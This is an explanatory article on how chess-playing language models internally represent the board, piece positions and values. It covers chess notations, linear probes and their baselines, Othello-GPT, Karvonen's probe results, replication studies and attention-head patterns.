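# How chess-playing language models represent the board, its regions and the value of pieces

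## Chess notation, language models and the tests used to look inside them

A language model is a program that continues text. Chess players record their games as text, one move after another, so a language model can play chess by taking the moves so far and outputting the next one. Researchers have trained some models only on game records, while general-purpose models have chess games among their other training text. A game record contains no picture of the board, and researchers study whether these models form an internal representation of one during training. Such a representation would consist of numbers that stand for which piece is on which square, which squares are next to each other, and what the pieces are worth.

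Chess is convenient for studying what language models represent internally because a few lines of ordinary code can turn any list of moves into the exact position. Researchers can then compare what they find inside a network with the true position, square by square. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) sorted 84 studies of chess from 2023 to 2026, on humans, engines and language models, by the aspect of play each examined. The studies of language models tended to focus on how a model represents the position and how well it handles unfamiliar ones. Ciancarini and Pareschi also caution that a system can represent a position correctly without understanding its strategic consequences, and that a strong move does not prove that the system had a plan.

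### Three ways to write down a position

In the chess opening called the Scandinavian Defence, White advances the pawn in front of the king and Black offers a trade of pawns. White takes the pawn, Black's queen recaptures on d5, and a white knight moves to c3, attacking the queen. Here is that position in three common text formats.

| Format | Text |
|---|---|
| PGN | 1. e4 d5 2. exd5 Qxd5 3. Nc3 |
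| UCI | e2e4 d7d5 e4d5 d8d5 b1c3 |
| FEN | rnb1kbnr/ppp1pppp/8/3q4/8/2N5/PPPP1PPP/R1BQKBNR b KQkq - 1 3 |

Portable Game Notation (PGN), defined in *PGN-Standard*, gives every square a two-character name. The first character is a letter for the file, or column, from a on the queenside edge to h on the kingside edge. The second is a digit for the rank, or row, from 1 on White's side to 8 on Black's. A move consists of a piece letter, omitted for pawns, followed by the destination square. An x marks a capture, and a plus sign marks a check.

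PGN usually omits a move's starting square. To place the pieces after Nc3, a model has to work out that only the knight on b1 could have gone there. A pawn capture always includes the file that the pawn came from, as in exd5. For other pieces, PGN adds details of the starting square only when two or more of the same type could legally move to the same square. This can depend on pieces that take no part in the move, as an example in the PGN standard shows. If White has knights on c3 and g1 that can both move to the empty square e2, the two moves are written Nce2 and Nge2. But if the white king is on e1, a black bishop is on b4 and d2 is empty, the knight on c3 cannot move without exposing its king to the bishop. Only the knight on g1 can then go to e2, so the move is written Ne2.

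UCI notation is named after the Universal Chess Interface, a protocol that chess engines use to exchange moves with the programs that display the board. It writes a move as the square a piece leaves followed by the square it reaches. The examples in the specification, *UCI (=universal chess interface)*, include e2e4, e7e8q for a pawn that promotes to a queen, and e1g1 for White's short castling. The format doesn't identify the moving piece. Three moves in the table end on d5, but the text doesn't show that the first two are pawn moves and the third is a capture by the queen. A model has to keep track of the queen's position on d8 to identify the capturing piece. In castling, it also has to infer the rook's move, since e1g1 gives only the king's.

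FEN, or Forsyth–Edwards Notation, records a single position without the moves that led to it, so it lacks the history a player needs to claim a draw by repetition. It lists the ranks from the eighth to the first, with capital letters for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares, so 3q4 means three empty squares, a black queen and four more empty squares. The remaining fields give the side to move, castling rights, a square for a possible en passant capture, the number of moves by either side since the last capture or pawn move, and the move number. The model is given the pieces but has to count squares to find the queen's file, and squares that touch on the board, such as d5 and d6, are far apart in the text. None of the three formats records that the knight attacks the queen.

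### Board regions and piece values

Players group the squares into regions. The centre is d4, e4, d5 and e5. The queenside runs from the a-file to the d-file, and the kingside runs from the e-file to the h-file. Single files, ranks and diagonals also count as regions, as do the squares around a king. Square names reflect some of these regions. For example, the name of every square on the e-file begins with e. A model that processes text one character at a time has this information in its input, while a model with a separate symbol for every move has to learn from the games alone that e4 and e5 are neighbours.

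The usual scale of piece values counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. The king has no point value because it cannot be captured. The material balance is the difference between the two sides' totals. In the Scandinavian position each side has lost one pawn and has 38 points left, so the balance is zero. If Black overlooks the threat and the knight takes the queen, the balance becomes nine in White's favour.

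The values assigned to chess pieces are rough averages, not part of the rules. In most tables published since the nineteenth century, the queen is worth between 8.5 and 10 pawns. A pair of bishops is worth about half a pawn more than the sum of their individual values, and knights are worth more when pawns block the lines. Chess engines score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and count king safety and piece activity as well as material. A score of +100 centipawns may therefore reflect an extra pawn or just better-placed pieces. Even if a network's activations predict an engine's score, the network may not hold a separate value for each type of piece.

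### How a transformer produces the next move

Language models handle text as tokens, which may be single characters, fragments of words or, in some chess models, whole moves. During training, the model receives a sequence and outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that this task reveals little about how a network performs it, in reply to the sceptical view that a model only learns which strings of words tend to follow which. Memorised sequences would be adequate for the first moves of a popular opening, but they are much less help once a game departs from them, as most games soon do.

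Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to the vector at position *t*:

$$x_t^{\text{mid}} = x_t^{l} + \sum_h \text{Att}_h(x_{\le t}^{l}), \qquad x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_t^{\text{mid}})$$

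The attention heads, written Att, bring in information from the current and earlier tokens. The MLP, a small network with one hidden layer, then processes the vector at each position separately. The vector *x* is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and position is an activation. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. No information flows backwards from later tokens, so the activation at Nc3 can depend on all five moves in the example but not on Black's later moves.

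Chess research applies this design to three kinds of model, which differ in their input. A move-sequence model, such as those Adam Karvonen trained, gets only the written record of a game, in PGN, UCI or a similar notation. A board-reading network gets the current position. Examples are the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero; Maia-3, which imitates human players; and a 270-million-parameter transformer from Anian Ruoss and colleagues that picks moves without searching ahead. An instruction-tuned model is a general language model trained further to follow requests, like those behind chat assistants. It gets whatever the user types, such as a list of moves, a FEN string or a description in words.

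The significance of finding the queen's location inside a network depends on the type of model. It is unsurprising in a board-reading network, which receives the position as input, so the interesting discoveries there concern what the network computes from it. In a move-sequence model, it means that the network has reconstructed the position from the moves. In an instruction-tuned model, its significance depends on the format of the prompt and on training text that outsiders usually cannot inspect.

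### Linear probes and their baselines

The standard tool for such discoveries is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. For chess, the researcher runs thousands of games through the network, saves the activation after each move, and labels it with the true contents of a square, say e4. There are thirteen possible labels: six types of piece in two colours, and empty. A linear probe computes

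$$p = \text{softmax}(xW)$$

where *x* is the activation, with *D* numbers, and *W* is a matrix of weights with *D* rows and thirteen columns. Multiplying the two gives one score per label, and softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. If "white knight" scores 4, "empty" scores 1 and the other eleven labels score 0, the probe assigns the knight a probability of about 0.80. With 512 numbers per activation, a probe for one square has 6,656 weights, and a set for the whole board has about 426,000.

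Each column of a linear probe's weight matrix *W* is a direction in activation space. The probe succeeds only if the property is encoded along such directions, where the next layer could also read it with a weighted sum. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer and can recover properties that a linear probe misses, but it may compute part of the property itself. Both kinds of probe find only properties that someone has chosen to label. Sparse autoencoders avoid this restriction by learning a large set of features without labels.

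Researchers compare a probe's accuracy with baselines because it means little by itself. In the Scandinavian position 34 of the 64 squares are empty, so a probe that always outputs "empty" is right on 53% of them, and one that outputs the usual occupant of each square at each stage of the game does better. One baseline is a probe on an untrained network, whose weights still have their random starting values. Such a network scrambles its input without destroying it, so a probe can still recover some facts about recent moves. Only the margin over this baseline reflects what training added. For another baseline, the researcher shuffles the labels, pairing each activation with the position from some other game, and trains the probe again. The activations are then unrelated to the labels, so any remaining accuracy on new games comes from how often each piece stands on each square.

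### What it means for a model to "track" the board

The word "track" can refer to three separate claims. The weakest is that a probe can decode the position from the activations. In the running example, the probe takes the activation after 3. Nc3 and outputs "black queen" for d5. It also performs as well on games it was not trained on, and outperforms the baselines there.

A claim about structure goes further and holds that the relations among the internal vectors mirror the relations among the things they stand for. For example, the direction for d5 might lie closer to those for d4 and e5 than to the one for a1, so that the directions are arranged like the squares on the board. Perfect decoding does not guarantee this, because sixty-four accurate probes could have directions with no pattern among them.

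An intervention tests the further claim that the model uses the representation to choose its moves. A researcher leaves the text of the game alone, changes the activation so that the probe outputs "empty" for d5, and checks whether the probability of queen moves from d5 falls. Decoding alone cannot establish this. Beckmann and Queloz explain that any network that learns to predict the output of a complicated process will contain quantities that correlate with the state of that process, because it has to compress its input. Drawing on recent work in philosophy, they reserve the word "representation" for a feature that plays a causal part in the relevant behaviour and helps to explain why the behaviour succeeds.

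A model could use a square-by-square record of the pieces to choose every move and still represent nothing about how the squares are arranged on the board.

### Othello-GPT

Research on whether language models represent the board began with chess, but the breakthrough came with Othello, a simpler game. In 2021 Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on chess moves and inferred from the predicted moves that the models tracked the position, but they did not examine how the models represented it internally. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied that question in *Emergent World Representations* using Othello, in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any enemy discs caught in a line between two of their own.

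Li and colleagues' model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary is 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a smaller collection of championship games. The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they retrained it from scratch without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. The error rate was still 0.02%.

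Linear probes trained to classify squares as black, white or empty had error rates of at least 20%, not much better than the 27–29% they had on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7% at the model's best layer, but their error stayed above 25% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board in a nonlinear form. They also plotted the probes' weights to look for the shape of the board. Neighbouring squares formed a rough grid, but a jumbled version of it also appeared for the untrained network, so the plot is weak evidence of structure.

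In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels. They coded each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, whereas probes for black and white levelled off at about 75%.

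Simple algebra explains the gap. Let *m* be +1 for a disc of the side to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let *s* be +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. A disc is black exactly when *m* × *s* = +1. If the network stores *m* and *s* along separate directions, a linear probe can recover either one, but no weighted sum of the two gives their product. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which is why the nonlinear probes succeeded. The 75% fits this explanation, because about 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, and a probe that identified all of those and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score about 76%.

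Linear probes on an untrained network with random weights scored 71–73% for Li and colleagues but about 35% for Nanda and colleagues, which is close to random guessing among three labels and worse than always answering "empty". The two teams presumably set up this baseline differently, so their margins over it are not comparable. This does not affect the contrast between 75% and 99.6%, because both figures come from linear probes on the same trained network.

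Both teams also tested whether the model uses its representation of the board. They edited the activations to change one square, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves in the altered position, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe's output matched the new board, and errors fell from 2.68 per case to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues flipped discs by adding a single vector at each layer, and errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10.

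Even in Othello, the network's internal board probably does not fully explain its predictions. From about the thirtieth move onwards, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board, which should not happen if the network always derives the moves from the board. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in these positions. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several mechanisms for predicting legal moves, perhaps including shortcuts that work once few empty squares remain.

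The mine/yours coding carries over to chess because the players also alternate. With Black to move in the Scandinavian position, the queen on d5 is "mine" and the knight on c3 is "yours", and every label flips after the next move. Tracking what is on each square is harder in chess than in Othello, because chess pieces move and are captured, and each square has thirteen possible states instead of three. An Othello disc may change colour but never leaves its square, so the list of moves shows which squares are occupied.

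## Reading the position of each piece from a model's activations

One way to test whether a move-sequence model tracks a piece's position is to give it the start of a move and have it predict the rest. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) did this in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, using UCI notation, in which every move begins with the square that the piece leaves. Their models had one token for each of the 64 squares. If the input was a game followed by the token f1, the model's next token was its prediction of where the piece on f1 would go.

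In one example, a white bishop stands on f1 with an open diagonal, so its legal destinations are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. An output of g1 would suggest that the model represents the wrong type of piece on f1, because bishops cannot move sideways. An output of g2 would fit the way a bishop moves, but it would be illegal because a white pawn stands there.

Toshniwal and colleagues trained models from scratch on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 games, using the 12-layer design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They tested the models on 1,000 positions that came 51 to 100 individual moves into games, none of which began in the same way as a training game. They left out pawns, which have few possible moves. The last three columns below show the number of errors per 1,000 prompts for the piece that moved next in the real game.

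| Training games | Legal, piece that moved next | Legal, another movable piece | Wrong piece type | Path blocked | Own king left in check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 1 | 10 | 12 |

When trained on enough games, the model almost stopped making moves that the piece could never make. Moves through blocked paths and moves that left its own king in check declined more slowly, probably because avoiding them requires knowing where several pieces are at once. Only one error was counted as a mistaken piece type, but the true number may be higher, because a model that mistook a queen for a rook would usually still output a legal queen move.

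The prompts for "another movable piece" are harder partly because they require moves a sensible player would not make. The model trained on 200,000 games left its king in check 49 times on these prompts. In 31 of those cases, it moved a king that was not in check onto an attacked square.

To prompt for a piece's current square, Toshniwal and colleagues also trained models on games in which a letter for the piece type preceded about 15% of moves, chosen at random. Given a game followed by N, such a model should output the square of a knight that can move. The model trained on 200,000 games gave a correct square for 100.0% of prompts that named the type of piece that moved next, and for 99.6% of prompts that named another type. With 15,000 games, the figures were 91.3% and 89.3%. The test games contained no letters before the prompt, but the letters in the training games gave the models information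 that UCI normally leaves out. The single wrong-type error in the table is therefore better evidence about models that learn from moves alone.

The models needed a long stretch of the game to do this well. When Toshniwal and colleagues limited attention to the most recent 50 tokens, or about 25 individual moves, the share of legal answers from the model trained on 50,000 games fell from 92.9% to 86.0%.

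Each prompt for a move tests only one piece, and the model's answer depends on the rules and players' habits as well as the position. A set of probes can read all 64 squares at once, without asking the model to choose a move.

### Karvonen's models and probes

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained an 8-layer model with 25 million parameters and a 16-layer model with 50 million. Both had activations of 512 numbers and were trained on 16 million human games in PGN from Lichess, a chess website. Each token was one of 32 characters, so Nf3 took three tokens and no token stood for a whole square.

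The 8-layer model made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the 16-layer model 99.8%. They scored 46% and 64% respectively, counting draws as half a win, against the lowest level of Stockfish, a leading open-source engine that plays at roughly 1300 Elo on that setting. Karvonen also checked 100 games for memorisation and found that, by the tenth move of each side, none matched any game in the training data.

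For each layer, Karvonen trained 64 linear probes, one per square, to choose among the thirteen labels. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, none of which were in the models' training data. To get the mine/yours coding, Karvonen trained one set of probes on positions with White to move and another on positions with Black to move. In the first set, a white knight always belongs to the side to move, so the probes don't need to compute the product that linear probes could not compute in Othello.

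The position is unsettled while a move such as Nf3 is only partly written, so the probes use activations from between moves. Karvonen explains in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, an earlier account of the project, that the probes for White use the activation at the full stop after each move number, just before White's move, and the probes for Black use the one at the space before Black's move. Karvonen also trained a single set of probes on both sides' turns, with pieces labelled white or black. It classified only 86% of squares correctly, while the separate sets in the same account reached 98% or more.

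In the final paper, the best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly for the 16-layer model and 99.1% for the 8-layer model. Both used activations from a layer some way before the last. Probes on untrained networks of the same sizes classified 74.7% and 75.0% of squares correctly.

### Why probes on an untrained network reach 75%

Most of the 75% accuracy comes from empty squares. A board with 24 pieces left has 40 empty squares, and three quarters of the board is 48 squares. A probe that recognises every empty square therefore needs to identify only eight of the 24 pieces to reach 75%.

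The probe can guess some of those pieces because even an untrained transformer's activations encode each token's place in the text. From this, the probe can estimate how far the game has gone and output the usual occupant of each square at that stage.

Karvonen's scores for the separate piece types fit this explanation. They use the F1 score, which for white knights, say, is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

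where *TP* is the number of knights the probe finds, *FP* the number of squares on which it wrongly outputs a knight, and *FN* the number of knights it misses. A probe gains nothing on this measure from squares that it correctly labels as something else. On the untrained networks, the score was about 0.82 for empty squares, 0.64–0.68 for kings, 0.64 for rooks and 0.60–0.64 for pawns, but only 0.47–0.52 for bishops and knights. Bishops and knights usually leave their starting squares early, while rooks and many pawns stay at home for longer and a castled king nearly always goes to one of two squares.

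### Pieces that have not moved

This baseline also raises a doubt about the trained models' results. In the Scandinavian position, 28 of the 30 remaining pieces are still on their starting squares. A probe could label nearly the whole board correctly even if the activation encoded only that the game was three moves old. If the test includes many such positions, 99.6% may overstate how well the model tracks pieces that move.

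In an appendix to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) scored a linear probe on the 8-layer chess model without counting empty squares or pieces on their starting squares. This lowered its F1 score only from 0.99 to 0.98.

After the first layer, the model's activations contain very little information about the board. Karvonen and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on these activations and used its features to reconstruct board positions. The reconstruction scored 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares were counted and 0.01 when they were excluded. Almost all of the 0.52 therefore came from information about the place in the text.

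The exclusion also makes the comparison with an untrained network clearer. Under this scoring, a linear probe reached an F1 of 0.26 on a randomly initialised network and 0.98 on the trained one. In a rougher check from Karvonen's earlier account, leaving the first five moves of each game out of the probes' training did not change their accuracy, which is consistent with this result.

Some of the probe's accuracy could still come from guessing. Human players put their pieces on familiar squares, so a knight that has left g1 is often on f3. A trained network could have learned many such patterns, including some that a probe on an untrained network cannot use. Games made of random legal moves are a better test because the moves don't follow human habits.

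### Accuracy for each type of piece

Karvonen reports F1 scores for layer 6 of the 8-layer model and layer 12 of the 16-layer model. "Own" pieces belong to the side to move.

| Piece | Own, 8 layers | Opponent's, 8 layers | Own, 16 layers | Opponent's, 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.983 |
| Queen | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.986 |
| Rook | 0.986 | 0.973 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
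| Bishop | 0.994 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Knight | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Pawn | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.994 | 0.997 |

Across the two models, the opponent's pieces score lower than the player's own in eleven of twelve comparisons. The lowest score in the 8-layer model is for the opponent's rooks, followed by the opponent's pawns. In the 16-layer model, the lowest score is for the opponent's king, and the scores for the opponent's queen and rooks are only slightly higher.

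Karvonen doesn't explain this difference. Information about its own side's pieces may be more useful to the model, because its next move must use one of them. The model may also have the most trouble updating the board for the last move, which is always the opponent's. The margins are small and come from one set of probes per model, so neither explanation has much support yet.

Every position contains exactly one opponent's king. If the probe also outputs exactly one per board, its F1 of 0.983 for that piece means that it puts the king on the wrong square in about one position in sixty. One might expect fewer errors, since PGN marks a check with a plus sign and the model needs the king's location to predict that sign.

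### From squares to whole boards

A single wrong square can make a position useless to a chess player, so accuracy per square is a lenient measure. Karvonen doesn't report how often the probes get all 64 squares right. If errors on different squares were independent, the shares would be

$$0.996^{64} \approx 0.77, \qquad 0.991^{64} \approx 0.56$$

for the 16-layer and the 8-layer model. On this assumption the probes would get at least one square wrong on nearly a quarter of boards for the larger model, and on 44% for the smaller one.

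Assuming that errors on different squares are independent gives close to the lowest possible share of entirely correct boards. At 99.6% accuracy per square, the average board has 64 × 0.004, or about 0.26, wrong squares. The share of entirely correct boards is lowest when no board has more than one error, and even then it is 74%. For the 8-layer model, the minimum is 42%.

Real errors probably cluster. If the probes put a knight on the wrong square, they make two mistakes, one on the knight's actual square and one on the square where they place it. If all errors came in such pairs, and the pairs were independent, about 88% of boards would be entirely right for the 16-layer model and 75% for the 8-layer one. If errors were also concentrated in a few confusing games, the shares would be higher still. We can't tell from Karvonen's figures which of these cases is closest, but 99.6% is not the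 share of whole positions that the probes recover.

The 16-layer model plays legal moves 99.8% of the time, well above any of these estimates. A move can still be legal if the model represents a distant piece on the wrong square, and the probes may miss information that the model has. In Karvonen's earlier account, probes on a 16-layer model trained on Lichess games for a similar length of time reached 98.6% accuracy, one percentage point less than in the paper. The improvement probably came from better probes. If errors on different squares were independent, it would raise the share of fully correct boards from 41% to 77%. A probe's accuracy is therefore only a lower limit on how much of the position a linear method can recover.

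### Replications on UCI games

Other researchers have repeated the experiment with different models and a different notation. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on UCI games, and 99.9% of its recommended moves were legal. They then trained linear probes on activations from 120,000 games. The probes' accuracy, precision, recall and F1 all exceeded 0.90 when averaged over the layers, and 0.94 at layers 7 and 8.

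This confirms that the result does not depend on PGN or on reading single characters. It is weaker than Karvonen's result, however, because an accuracy of 0.94 leaves almost four wrong squares per board. Davis and Sukthankar labelled the pieces as white or black and do not mention separate probes for White's and Black's turns, which may explain part of the gap. Their two-page paper gives no figures for an untrained network, so it is unknown how much of the accuracy is due to training.

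Balogh and Jelasity (2026) ran a larger replication in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 models on UCI games, all with the 12-layer GPT-2 design and 86 million parameters. The models differed in their training objective and in their training games, which were human games, engine games or sequences of random legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer after each complete move and tested the probes on 15,000 new games.

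They also reported a stricter measure, accuracy on "piece squares", which are squares that hold a piece or where the probe predicts one. This measure excludes correctly labelled empty squares. The table shows results for four of the six sets of training games. In the "joint" columns, the network was trained both to predict the next token and to make the position readable by a linear probe.

| Training games | All squares | Piece squares | All squares, joint | Piece squares, joint |
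|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 84.2% | 60.1% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| 10 million random | 95.5% | 88.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 90.1% | 74.7% | 98.8% | 96.8% |
| 16 million Lichess | 97.0% | 91.8% | 100.0% | 99.99% |

The model trained on Lichess games to predict the next token is the most similar to Karvonen's. Its probes classified 97.0% of squares correctly, but they were wrong on about one in twelve of the squares that held a piece. Balogh and Jelasity found that the probes were biased towards "empty" and became worse at locating pieces as games went on. Accuracy over all squares stayed high because captures left more squares empty. Giving squares with pieces more weight when training the probes helped only slightly.

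These figures probably understate what the networks contain, because Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, and in Karvonen's models the board was easiest to read before that layer. Neither the size of the network nor the use of a linear probe limits the accuracy, since joint training gives the same design a virtually perfect record of the board. Training on the next token alone produces a less exact record, at least in the last layer.

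The probes found pieces with 88.1% accuracy in the model trained on 10 million random games. Human opening habits, such as moving a knight to f3, cannot explain this result because the moves were random. The probes could still be guessing from the stage of the game, since some pieces in random games stay on their starting squares.

Balogh and Jelasity used one set of probes for both sides' turns and labelled the pieces white or black. Karvonen did the same in the test that reached only 86%, but Balogh and Jelasity's probes reached 97.0%. If a network stored only the owner of each piece and the side to move, along separate directions, a linear probe could not recover colours this well. Their networks must therefore encode something closer to the colours themselves. Othello-GPT and Karvonen's models both use mine/yours coding, but a move-sequence model can also represent the board in other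 ways.

None of these studies counts the boards that a probe gets entirely right. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, apply that stricter standard to networks they train to output the position directly. After every move, the network has to predict 75 labels, one for each of the 64 squares and eleven for details such as castling rights and the move counters. A single wrong label makes the whole answer wrong.

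Walker and Lyons tested their networks on human games and on random legal games cut to the same lengths. On human games, the differences between designs had largely disappeared by about 18 million parameters. On random games, they remained up to the largest networks trained, which had about 43 million. Good results on human games can therefore hide mistakes in how a network updates the board. Their networks saw the correct position throughout training, so the scores do not carry over to models that learn only from moves. The method can still be used on such models, and applying it to Karvonen's probes would replace the 77% estimate with an actual count for both human and random games.

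## How a model works out the board from a list of moves

An ordinary chess program stores a board and updates it after every move. A transformer can't simply do the same, because its activation after layer 6 at one move depends on the activations after layer 5 and below at earlier moves. If the network finishes its board for one move only at layer 6, it can't use that board for later moves until layer 7, which is too late to help build their boards at layer 6. A comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a post about the Othello model, gives this as a reason it is hard to write a tidy algorithm into such a network by hand.

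A network can reuse partial boards computed in lower layers, but each reuse takes up a layer, and most games have far more moves than the network has layers. It therefore has to rebuild much of the position from the written moves at every turn. Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (2025) described the mechanism as unknown and proposed an algorithm for how a GPT-2-style transformer trained on PGN games rebuilds the position. A method worked out by hand, without reference to any trained network, shows what such an algorithm has to do.

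### Finding a position by addition

Let *n*(*p*, *s*) be 1 if piece *p*, say a black queen, stands on square *s*, and 0 otherwise. After any number of moves,

$$n(p,s) = n_{\text{start}}(p,s) + \text{arrivals} - \text{departures} - \text{captures}$$

where the last three terms count how often such a piece has arrived on the square, left it or been captured there. This form suits a transformer because an attention head outputs a weighted sum of vectors from the current and earlier tokens. The weights add up to 1, so a head that spreads them evenly gives an average, and the network has to allow for the number of moves to recover a count.

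The Scandinavian game makes a good test if Black's attacked queen retreats to a5, since three different pieces have then stood on d5.

| Move | What PGN leaves out | Change on d5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. e4 | The pawn came from e2 | None |
| 1... d5 | The pawn came from d7 | Black pawn +1 |
| 2. exd5 | The pawn came from e4 and took a pawn | Black pawn −1, white pawn +1 |
| 2... Qxd5 | The queen came from d8 and took a pawn | White pawn −1, black queen +1 |
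| 3. Nc3 | The knight came from b1 | None |
| 3... Qa5 | The queen came from d5 | Black queen −1 |

All three totals for d5 are zero, so the square is empty. If the sum left out captures, it would give two pieces on d5, because three arrived and only one left.

The addition is easy once each move's vector includes the departure square and the captured piece, but PGN often omits the square and always omits the captured piece. When White plays exd5, the notation is enough to work out that the pawn came from e4, but identifying the captured piece requires information about what was on d5. An attention head could copy in the information that a black pawn had arrived there, and the MLP could then combine "capture on d5" with "black pawn on d5" to produce "black pawn removed from d5".

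An MLP can do this because its hidden units respond nonlinearly to their inputs. Suppose a unit adds two signals, each equal to 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and produces a large output only if the sum exceeds 1.5. It then responds only when both conditions hold.

Black's recapture raises the same problem. To work out that Qxd5 removes a white pawn, the network first has to compute the result of exd5, so a run of captures on one square may need several successive layers. A head that gives much more weight to recent moves could shorten the chain by picking out exd5 as the latest move to d5. But it would give almost no weight to a rook move made thirty moves earlier, even if the rook is still on the square it moved to. Heads that differ in how strongly they favour recent moves could handle both cases.

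With UCI, the difficult part is identifying the piece that moved. The model can recognise the queen in d5a5 by tracing it back through d8d5 to the queen's starting square, or from the way the piece has moved. In either notation, the model also has to infer the rook's move in castling and which pawn an en passant capture removes, since that pawn is not on the square where the capturing pawn lands.

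### What attention heads read

The sum treats each side's pieces separately, and many heads in trained models also separate the two players' moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes heads in Othello-GPT that read only the past moves of the player whose turn it is, and others that read only the opponent's. Such heads make up a large share of the heads in an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, and they appear even in a one-layer model.

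In chess, the closest evidence comes from Davis and Sukthankar's 2024 study, *Decoding Chess Mastery*. They examined Toshniwal and colleagues' 12-layer model, which reads each UCI move as separate departure and arrival squares. They ran the first 20 tokens, or ten individual moves, of 1,000 Lichess games through it. For each of the model's 144 attention heads, they averaged the attention weights over all the games and looked for regular patterns, and four appeared most often.

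| Pattern | Heads | Tokens that receive most of the attention |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 3 | Past departure squares when the model is choosing a departure square, past arrival squares when it is choosing an arrival square |
| Big checkers | 20 | Both squares of every past move by one player |
| Columns | 7 | Past squares of one kind, either departure or arrival |
| Window pane | 7 | In the example shown, White's past arrival squares when the model is choosing where a white piece will go, and all tokens about equally otherwise |

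Some of the "big checkers" heads follow the side to move and others follow its opponent, as one would expect in a model that uses mine/yours coding. Heads that separate departures from arrivals would supply two of the terms in the sum. Nearly all the heads with these four patterns are in the first seven layers, where they would have to be if the network were building the board before choosing a move.

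Other heads attend to the history more selectively. Two in the first layer attend to the token four places back, which is the same part of the player's own previous move. One in the third layer attends to the departure square just written when the model is predicting where the piece will go, and to both players' most recent arrival squares when it is predicting which piece will move.

These patterns fit the addition method but are weak evidence for it. An attention weight shows which tokens a head reads, not what it copies from them. Averaging also hides the most relevant behaviour, because a head that always found the last move to touch d5 would attend to a different token in each game, and its average would be spread over many tokens. Davis and Sukthankar found three heads with diffuse averages in the last layer, and they suspect that these heads depend heavily on the position. They deliberately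 did not study how the model represents the board, and they did not switch off any heads to see whether the model's moves changed.

When Toshniwal and colleagues limited the model's attention to the latest 50 tokens, it gave fewer legal answers, which is more direct evidence that old moves matter. Earlier moves could still have influenced the answers indirectly, through information passed from token to token through the layers, but this evidently did not replace reading those moves directly.

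### Where in the network the board becomes readable

If the network works out the board in stages, probes should be more accurate at deeper layers, at least until the layers that compute the output. Karvonen trained separate probes on every layer and found this pattern. Accuracy peaked at layer 6 in the 8-layer model, while the 16-layer model did not reach comparable accuracy until layer 12. Both layers are three quarters of the way through their models.

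The 8-layer model computes the board with about 99% accuracy per square in six layers, but the deeper model takes 12 to reach that level. Karvonen points out that one might expect a network to compute the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose the move. One likely reason for the delay is that training doesn't reward finishing sooner. It scores only the predicted character, so a board completed at layer 12 is as good as one completed at layer 6 if the last four layers can still use it. The deeper model's board was also more accurate in the end, so at least some of the additional layers may have been useful.

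The three-quarters figure doesn't hold for every model. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer model on UCI games, and their probes were most accurate at layers 7 and 8, about 60–65% of the way through (*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*). A network could also represent most of the position in earlier layers, in a form that linear probes miss.

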